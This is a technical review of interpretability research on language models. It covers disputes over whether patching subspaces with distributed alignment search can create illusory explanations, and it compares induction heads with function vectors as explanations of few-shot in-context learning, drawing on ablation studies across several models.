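Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the proposed test can reject a good direction. In the small network, the third unit, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the obvious place to find $x$. But this direction is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which the output weights map to zero, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which affects the output. They calculate that patching along the second part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

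That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of about 0.45. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5. But the test still cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. The network has only one output, so the readable part of every direction points along $(0, 2, 1)$, and the suspect direction $v$ passes too.

Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on the 1.8 figure. The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, while later weights determine which directions affect the output. These need not be the same directions, so a genuine representation may well include a part that later weights ignore. They see finding such a part as simply a discovery about a distributed representation, one spread over many units.

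Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network are partly arbitrary. If a researcher rotates the coordinates so that $v$ becomes one of the hidden units, that unit appears to carry $x$ to the output, while one of the other two units becomes disconnected and the other dormant. They argue that such a rotation is less reasonable in a real transformer, where it would mix MLP units with other components that seem to have different functions.

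The two groups also disagree about how to score a patch. Wu and colleagues consider the search for an MLP direction a failure, because patching the direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, whereas their own studies have reached about 85% on another task. They point out that a logit difference can fall by half with almost no practical effect, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small's logit difference on these prompts averages about 3.3, so losing nearly half of it is substantial.

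Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads carry the position signal, so no single component should be expected to change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' data support this. When they trained a direction on each layer-8 head separately, none of the directions changed any answers. Yet leaving S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 out of a joint patch weakened its effect the most. Counting only changed answers can therefore miss a head's contribution.

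Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model complete a fact about one landmark with the answer for another. Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The result shows that a patch can force a particular answer, but it is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

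### What the two sides agree on

The two groups largely agree about where the position variable is. Wu and colleagues changed 70% of the answers by patching the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% by patching the MLP, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Both groups also want tests on prompts that differ from the training data. They disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP would mean. Makelov and colleagues think that it creates a pathway the model does not normally use, while Wu and colleagues think that it would reveal a latent causal structure in the network.

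The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Geiger also co-wrote Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of the objection. That version keeps the word "illusion" in its title and adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

The experiment with random weights is the strongest evidence on either side of the claim that a model normally carries a variable in a particular layer. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch there cannot show that the layer has learned about them. Removing the disconnected part is a less decisive test, for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

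Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest using a patch of the whole state as the reference. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\text{effect of whole} \approx \text{effect of } v + \text{effect of the rest}$$

By this estimate, the rest of the layer-8 MLP pushes the logit difference back by about 55 percentage points. Even the well-supported residual stream direction has a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the training objective, which usually rewards DAS for any increase in the effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a variable more cleanly. But comparing a direction's effect with the whole component's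 would miss the problem in the small network, where patching $v$ and patching all three units both give 5.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS searches only for linear subspaces, so it can miss a variable that a model stores in some other form. It uses a rotation $\phi$ to turn an activation into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with values from another input, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into an activation. The obvious remedy is to let $\phi$ be a more flexible invertible map. With either kind of map, if the network's outputs always change as a given algorithm's would, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

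Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is almost uninformative if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves the task. They assume that the set of inputs is countable, that every input has a different activation at each layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has at least one activation that would produce it. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the layers.

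Under these assumptions, each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map $\phi$ can compute the algorithm's variable from the activation. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an activation that leads to the required output. The map itself can therefore implement the algorithm that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on the IOI task with an algorithm that has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, patches gave the right answer essentially 100% of the time in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps' scores followed the model's own performance much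 more closely.

Restricting the maps to rotations therefore restores much of the claim's content, because it leaves the map far less room to do the computation itself. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, the intermediate comparisons were hard to find in the third layer using rotations, but could be found in every layer using nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, which is the dilemma in their title. Researchers had already faced the same problem with powerful probes.

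Testing on new data also constrains the map, without requiring it to be linear. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the nonlinear map for IOI on different names, it failed. Its earlier success had depended on names in its training data, so that success could not support a general claim about how the model handles the task.

### When a linear map is still too flexible

The same four authors also worked on Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026). *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can produce false matches too. The team used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than standard DAS. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that seemed to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule English doesn't have. The map had joined a direction that distinguishes men from women to another that controls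 the verb.

This resembles the small network of Makelov and colleagues, but neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The model may use both for other purposes, so removing a disconnected part may not expose the false match.

The team also matched Llama-3.1-8B to an algorithm for two-digit addition with a separate variable for carrying the one. This variable is more plausible, but deleting the two dimensions they had found for it reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.1% on average. The result gives little reason to think that the model normally uses those two dimensions to add, although *Parasite Features* acknowledges that the model could have compensated for their loss.

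Plain rotations did much worse than the more flexible maps on both tasks, although the team proved that rotations can also produce false matches under stricter conditions. Some researchers now combine several safeguards. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) limits DAS to linear subspaces, reports only the improvement over controls that include random subspaces, and tests whether the learned subspace transfers to other types of context.

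## Induction heads and function vectors as explanations of few-shot learning

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called few-shot learning. For example, given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a good model continues with "Cairo". Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that the model relies on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The other is that it relies on heads whose output carries a compact code for the task, called a function vector. In this example, the code would mean something like "name the capital".

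The example is hard to explain with induction heads. The current token is the last colon, and the earlier colons came before "Paris" and "Tokyo", so a head that copied literally would promote one of those. "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt, so induction heads can produce it only if they do something more abstract than copying.

### The induction circuit

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues described an induction circuit they found in two-layer models. It needs both layers because the key at each position in the first layer depends only on the token at that position, not on the previous token. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again. A previous-token head in the first layer has added information about "Mrs" to the residual stream at "Dursley", so the induction head in the second layer can find "Dursley" and copy it.

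In symbols, let $t_j$ be the vector for the token at position $j$, and let $P$ be the matrix through which the previous-token head writes. The stream at $j$ is then $t_j + P\,t_{j-1}$. Leaving out scaling and everything else in the stream, the induction head's attention score from the current position $i$ to $j$ is

$$t_i^\top W_{QK}\,(t_j + P\,t_{j-1})$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In an induction head, the second term dominates and is largest when $t_{j-1}$ is the same token as $t_i$. None of this depends on which tokens they are, so the circuit also works on sequences of random tokens. If there is no match, the head attends to the first token in the text and does almost nothing.

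Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked this account in other two-layer models by replacing each head's attention with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of what the model loses when that head is ablated. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore came from something other than standard induction, even in a very small model.

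Larger models are harder to take apart, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a typical score. They take 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, repeat them as $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that head $a$ pays from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence:

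$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They divide this by the total attention to get a score from 0 to 1, then average the score over 1,000 random sequences, where ordinary word statistics can't help. But the score measures only where a head attends, so a head could score highly without copying anything.

### What Olsson and colleagues claimed

Within three months after induction heads were first described, nearly the same team at Anthropic proposed that they might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). The team called its evidence "preliminary and indirect". To explain more than literal copying, it suggested a fuzzy version of the circuit, in which the head attends to an earlier token that resembles the current one in some respect and promotes something that resembles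 the token that followed it.

By in-context learning they mostly did not mean few-shot learning. They meant that a model predicts text better when it has more of the text to go on, and they measured this by comparing the model's loss at two points:

$$\text{in-context learning} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

$L_n$ is the average loss at the $n$th token, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

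In-context learning can be measured by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It was below 0.15 before the jump and stayed at about 0.4 afterwards. A difference of 0.4 means that the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they developed little in-context learning.

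In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models were better after the jump at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Induction heads would produce both changes.

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

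$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This change replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time in models of up to six layers. In the models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, which they considered strong causal evidence. They considered the evidence from the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, where removing a head can also disturb the MLPs that use its output.

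"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and draws on at most 15 snapshots from each training run. It rates the evidence from these models as correlational. The sudden improvement in in-context learning during training might instead mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be only one of several results of that change, and in a large model the others might matter more.

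The best evidence that large models use fuzzy induction came from a few examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model had a high induction score on random tokens and also worked on a small classification task. Each line of the prompt had a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number for that combination of categories, as in "June grape: 1". At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the four combinations. Copying is enough for this task once the head has found the right line, because the answer is already in the prompt, but it is not enough to produce "Cairo".

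The loss measure is also a poor guide to few-shot learning. It was about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one, although OpenAI had reported in its 2020 GPT-3 paper that few-shot learning improves with size. Olsson and colleagues attributed this to large models gaining most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The measure starts at the 50th token, so it excludes whatever a model has learned by then. Ten pairs of countries and capitals take up about 40 tokens, so a model could learn the whole task before that point.

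### Function vectors

Two groups working independently proposed the second explanation, and neither shares an author with the Anthropic papers. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about the task itself.

1. They ran the model on 100 prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples, and averaged every head's output at the last token. For head $a$ and task $t$, call this average $\bar a^t$.
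2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, giving for instance "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Egypt:", so that the examples no longer showed how to get from a country to its capital.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced one head's output with $\bar a^t$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose.

The function vector score of a head is this rise, averaged over prompts and tasks:

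$$S_{FV}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]\,\big]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. With invented figures, if "Cairo" has a probability of 0.20 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the score on that prompt is 0.05. This is about as large as the scores get. The best head in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, averaged roughly 0.053.

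Several such heads together have a much larger effect. Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads and added up their average outputs for a task, which gives the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t$$

They then added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including naming capitals, finding antonyms and translating into French. They used more heads for larger models.

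| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These tests include only questions that the model gets right with ten correct examples, so the percentages are shares of the questions it could already answer. The results without examples are more impressive, because examples with shuffled answers still indicate that the answer should be, say, a capital city. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," by writing about tulips and windmills, but with the vector for capitals it wrote about Amsterdam.

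Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector simply raises the scores of all plausible answers. The vector for capitals, converted directly into logits, favours Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the real vectors, to the same degree. Without examples, the substitute for capitals reached 58.1% accuracy, against 83.2% for the real vector, but the substitute for antonyms reached only 4.8%, against 48.2%. Raising the scores of likely answers therefore explains much of the effect for capitals but very little of it for antonyms.

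Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, got much the same result without singling out any heads. They gave a model the examples followed by a dummy question, saved the whole residual stream at the last token after a middle layer, and inserted it at the same layer in a prompt with a different question and no examples. Over 18 tasks and several models, this kept 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without the inserted vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

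Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. The examples changed verbs to the past tense, but the vector came from prompts that changed them to "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Later layers could still attend to the past-tense examples but evidently made little use of them. They studied only simple tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

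Later work has partly filled the first of these gaps. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a separate vector for each example by hiding the others from the last token. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the full function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The heads also gave more weight to examples that identify the task clearly. In a list of capitals, "Singapore: Singapore" would be unclear because it also fits the rule "repeat the word".

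### Removing induction heads from larger models

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) provides the strongest support for the first explanation in larger models. Neither author had worked on the Anthropic papers. They ablated heads in large models and measured few-shot accuracy directly, neither of which Olsson and colleagues had done. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by induction score and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

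In the pattern-recognition tasks, the model had to label strings of letters or pairs of words by a hidden rule, usually as "Foo" or "Bar". In the repetition task, "X H X H" is Foo and "Z E W F" is Bar. In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal gets one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession gets the other. The table gives accuracy with ten examples; guessing would score 50%.

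| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama: word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2: repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2: word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing the top 3% of Llama's heads eliminated nearly all of its ability on the repetition task, while removing random heads did much less damage. The effect was weaker in InternLM2. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model improved when given ten examples instead of none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut Llama's improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. The pattern held for most other tasks, but not for detecting hate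 speech.

They also left the heads in place and blocked only the induction pattern, so that no token could attend to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. In Llama, this did about as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it usually did more. They took this as evidence that the heads matter because of induction. But at the final colon, the blocked tokens are the labels of the examples. Todd and colleagues had found that their heads also attend mostly to the examples' answers, so the block would stop a head from extracting information about the task as well as from copying a label.

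The right label also always appears in the prompt in these tasks, so they don't test the harder case where the model must produce an answer, such as "Cairo", that isn't in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

### Why nobody had compared the two

By 2024 there was good evidence for both explanations, but it came from different kinds of experiments. Olsson and colleagues had removed heads from small models and measured the loss late in a text. Todd and colleagues had inserted vectors into larger models and measured answers to short questions. These results could hardly contradict each other, because the same model could need its induction heads and also respond to an inserted function vector.

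Researchers used "in-context learning" for both the drop in loss and few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt think this shared name was the main reason researchers assumed that what explained one would explain the other.

The two groups of heads also overlap. Todd and colleagues found that three of GPT-J's ten best function vector heads had fairly high induction scores, at 0.31, 0.49 and 0.56. Removing the top induction heads may therefore remove some function vector heads too, and removing random heads for comparison does not control for that. To separate the two explanations, researchers had to score every head on both measures in the same models, then remove heads of one kind while keeping the other.

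## Comparing the two kinds of head by ablation

Yin and Steinhardt made this comparison in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. Neither had worked on the papers that proposed the two explanations, though Neel Nanda, an author of both Anthropic papers, gave them feedback.

They gave every head an induction score and a function vector score, computing the second on 26 of the 37 tasks they took from Todd and colleagues. To avoid testing heads on the tasks used to find them, they tested on the other 11 tasks and eight more. Few-shot accuracy is the average over these 19 test tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

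### Two lists of heads

In each model, Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by each score, which is about 20 heads in the largest models. In seven models, the two lists had no heads in common. In the other five, they shared between 5% and 15% of their heads. The function vector heads were usually in slightly later layers.

The two scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function vector score. The earlier ablations of induction heads did not control for this correlation.

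### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt first used mean ablation to remove the top heads on each list without any correction, from 1% to 20% of the model's heads. Removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. The gap between the two kinds of head narrowed as more heads were removed, perhaps only because longer lists share more heads.

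They then repeated the experiment with a control they call exclusion. In a model with 1,024 heads, removing 5% means removing 51 heads. To choose 51 induction heads, they ranked all heads by induction score, excluded the 20 with the highest function vector scores, and took the top 51 that remained. To choose function vector heads, they instead excluded the 20 with the highest induction scores.

In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Most of the harm in the uncorrected experiment therefore seems to come from heads that score highly on both measures. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The main results also held when Yin and Steinhardt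 replaced each head's output with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head.

This is good evidence that a high induction score doesn't make a head important for few-shot learning in a larger model. It is weaker evidence about how the function vector heads work, for two reasons.

The way heads are selected gives function vector heads an advantage in this comparison. The function vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, which is close to what the ablation measures, while the induction score depends only on attention. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

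Exclusion also spares only the top 2% of induction heads. Function vector heads tend to rank just below that cutoff, so many of the ones Yin and Steinhardt removed probably still had fairly high induction scores. The experiment therefore can't show that function vector heads work without any form of induction.

### Why the loss measure gives the opposite result

Yin and Steinhardt ran the same ablations on 10,000 texts and measured the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

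The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since on the older measure the newer study agrees that induction heads matter more.

The measure can also hide damage. Let $\delta_n$ be the increase in loss at the $n$th token after an ablation. The measure is $L_{50} - L_{500}$, so the ablation changes it by

$$\delta_{50} - \delta_{500}.$$

In an invented example, removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both the 50th and 500th tokens, so the measure does not change. Removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.20 at the 500th, so the measure falls by 0.15, even though this ablation raises the loss less at both positions.

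Something like this happens in real models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), none of whom had worked on the earlier study, repeated the exclusion experiment with new models and plotted the damage at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. When they removed 9% of heads, the damage from losing function vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In their ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, induction heads contributed more to the improvement between early and late tokens, but function vector heads remained more important for the late predictions themselves.

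### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored heads at eight points in the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. Many of them had started out as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

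Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did. Function vector heads therefore can't explain the earliest gains. Induction heads may explain those gains, even if a finished model can do without most of its induction heads. Ablating heads at these early checkpoints would test this.

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. The model would learn the simpler induction mechanism first, and some of its heads would then develop the more effective function vector mechanism. This fits the order in which the two kinds of head emerge and the one-way change from induction to function vector heads, but it doesn't explain the function vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training.

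The other conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with a second mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because the heads also do other work, even though they still perform induction. This would explain why the scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads without notable induction scores still harms performance a lot. However, their ablation excluded only the top 2% of induction heads, which weakens the objection.

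### Models that reuse their layers

Kapl and colleagues wanted to know whether the way a model acquires its layers affects which heads it relies on. They compared three models of the same final depth, 36 layers, trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

- The ordinary model had 36 separate layers from the start.
- The grown model started with four layers. At intervals during training, the researchers duplicated its middle four layers, and the copies then trained separately.
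- The looped model ran one block of eight layers twice in every pass, so it had only 28 different layers.

In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more. This confirms Yin and Steinhardt's main result in newly trained models. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

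In the grown model, the reason may be that heads were copied as the model grew. The researchers traced its 12 strongest induction heads back to four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the 12 came from two heads that already had high induction scores before the first duplication. The strongest function vector heads appeared later and came mostly from other original heads, including six from two heads in a different layer.

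How much a model relies on induction heads thus depends partly on how its developers build it. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference between the three could be due to chance. The looped model also has fewer parameters than the other two.

### Training on extra repetition

If induction heads are a step towards few-shot learning, encouraging them to form early might help. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The snippets were common at first and tapered off to nothing by the end of training. They trained all models of the same size with the same amount of computation.

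The snippets made little difference on standard few-shot benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, a version that mixed forward and reversed copies averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on ordinary text. On tasks like those of Todd and colleagues, the models performed about equally at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model did clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

Sabry and Belz conclude that increasing induction activity does not reliably improve few-shot learning. Their results support this in the smaller models, where the snippets produced more induction heads but no clear benefit. The results from the largest models do not support it, because the ordinary model had more induction activity and also did better on the function tasks, as one would expect if induction helped. Its induction scores were higher, and 12 of its heads had a positive score, against 6 in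 the model given snippets. The snippets also displaced ordinary text, and the models that received them were worse at predicting it.

They also removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer. The table gives the change in accuracy on the function tasks, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | Copy snippets: induction heads | Copy snippets: random heads |
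|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads consistently did more harm than removing random ones. This does not contradict the exclusion experiment, because Sabry and Belz did not exclude the function vector heads from removal. They also selected one head from every layer, even layers without a real induction head. In the ordinary models, only 3 of 12, 7 of 30 and 12 of 30 selected heads had a positive induction score. The rise of 17% after removing random heads from the smallest model suggests that the ablation results are noisy.

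### Induction over classes instead of tokens

The exclusion experiment ranks heads by how well they match identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues also proposed fuzzy induction, in which a head matches similar tokens. Such a head might not score highly on random tokens, which have no useful similarities to match.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a mechanism of this kind. They had no part in any of the earlier studies. They used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B, on prompts that label sentences with invented words. For example, each complaint might be followed by "bar" and each compliment by "foo", and the model has to label one more sentence. They trace the answer through these main steps:

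1. About 20 heads in the middle layers read each example sentence and write its class, such as "complaint", into the residual stream at the label that follows.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence. In Qwen, two heads do much of this.
3. About 90 "reader" heads in later layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy them.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push down the label that appeared most recently, which offsets a bias towards recent examples.

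This is the induction circuit, except that the model stores and matches the class of a sentence instead of a single token. Gao and Gao describe the readers as, in effect, "induction heads keyed on a class".

They checked what the model stores at a label by changing one thing at a time and measuring the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one. When they replaced an example sentence with one of the other class but kept its label, the margin fell by 2.87. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by just 0.08. Patching only the keys at the labels, in the layers that contain the readers, produced 2.35 of the 2.87 fall. When they instead swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, patching only the values in those layers produced 86% of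 the effect. So the heads find a label by the class of its sentence and copy the label itself.

The circuit as a whole is less complete. Gao and Gao kept 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads at the end of the prompt, together with the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on a similar prompt. They report that this preserves about 60% of the margin. Their figures work out to 59% for labels that are rare words but 49% for labels such as "foo". Keeping random sets of about the same number of heads preserved much less. The test leaves the model intact over the rest of the prompt, so it still stores the classes there for the circuit to read.

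With 189 heads, the circuit's margin was more than twice the full model's. Gao and Gao attribute the excess to additional brake heads outside the circuit.

The readers are not simply the heads with the highest induction scores. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 16 highest-scoring heads raised the margin by about 1, because those heads normally keep some readers from attending to the labels. A standard induction score can therefore pick out heads that hinder a task the model solves by a kind of induction.

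Two other studies describe induction over something more abstract than tokens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high, as in "1 + 1 = 3". A group of heads, arranged much like an induction circuit, carries the operation "add one" from the examples to the new sum, rather than copying an answer.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) connects this idea to function vectors. It cites an earlier finding that function vector heads largely overlap with "symbolic induction heads" (a correlation of 0.82), which continue a pattern of variables, such as A-B-A, whatever the tokens are. The researchers extracted function vectors for two such patterns in Gemma 2 2B and added them to prompts without examples. They then removed heads to see which the vector's effect still depended on.

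| Accuracy without examples | A-B-A | A-B-B |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| With function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

If the vector contains what the symbolic induction heads would have written, the model should no longer need those heads once it has the vector. This held for A-B-B and partly for A-B-A. The model still needed the retrieval heads, which fetch the actual token. For these patterns, a function vector may therefore be largely the output of an abstract form of induction. This is close to the conjecture that function vector heads combine induction with something else, but the experiment covers only two simple patterns in one model.

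### Function vectors and the format of the prompt

The rival explanation has also needed revision. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a task's function vector stays the same when the task is presented differently. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and causes. Each relation appeared in three formats: English examples, French or Spanish examples, and multiple-choice questions.

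Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. In the largest Llama model, vectors from the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. Most of each vector therefore seems to reflect the format, and only a small part distinguishes relations such as antonyms and plurals.

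In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". The model tended to translate the word. Adding a function vector from English antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French antonyms favoured the beginnings of French words for the opposite. A vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

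Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. Of the 20 best heads of this kind, at most four were also among the top 20 function vector heads in any of the models. In the "salty" example, the sum of the outputs from the heads they found raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format the outputs came from. But these summed vectors generally had weaker effects than function vectors in a matching format, and they had very little effect in prompts without examples.

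When the researchers patched activations from one format into another, they still identified the same function vector heads as the ones that affect the answer, so these results do not restore support for induction heads. The results instead change the description of these heads' output, which is closer to "answer with an English antonym" than to the idea of opposites.

### What remains of the original claim

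Induction heads matter when a model has to continue a sequence by recalling what followed a token earlier. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zero-ablated all the induction heads in three models and tested them on synthetic sequences of tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. There is also still good evidence that induction heads help models predict later tokens better than earlier ones, though in larger models this effect weakens relative to that of function vector heads.

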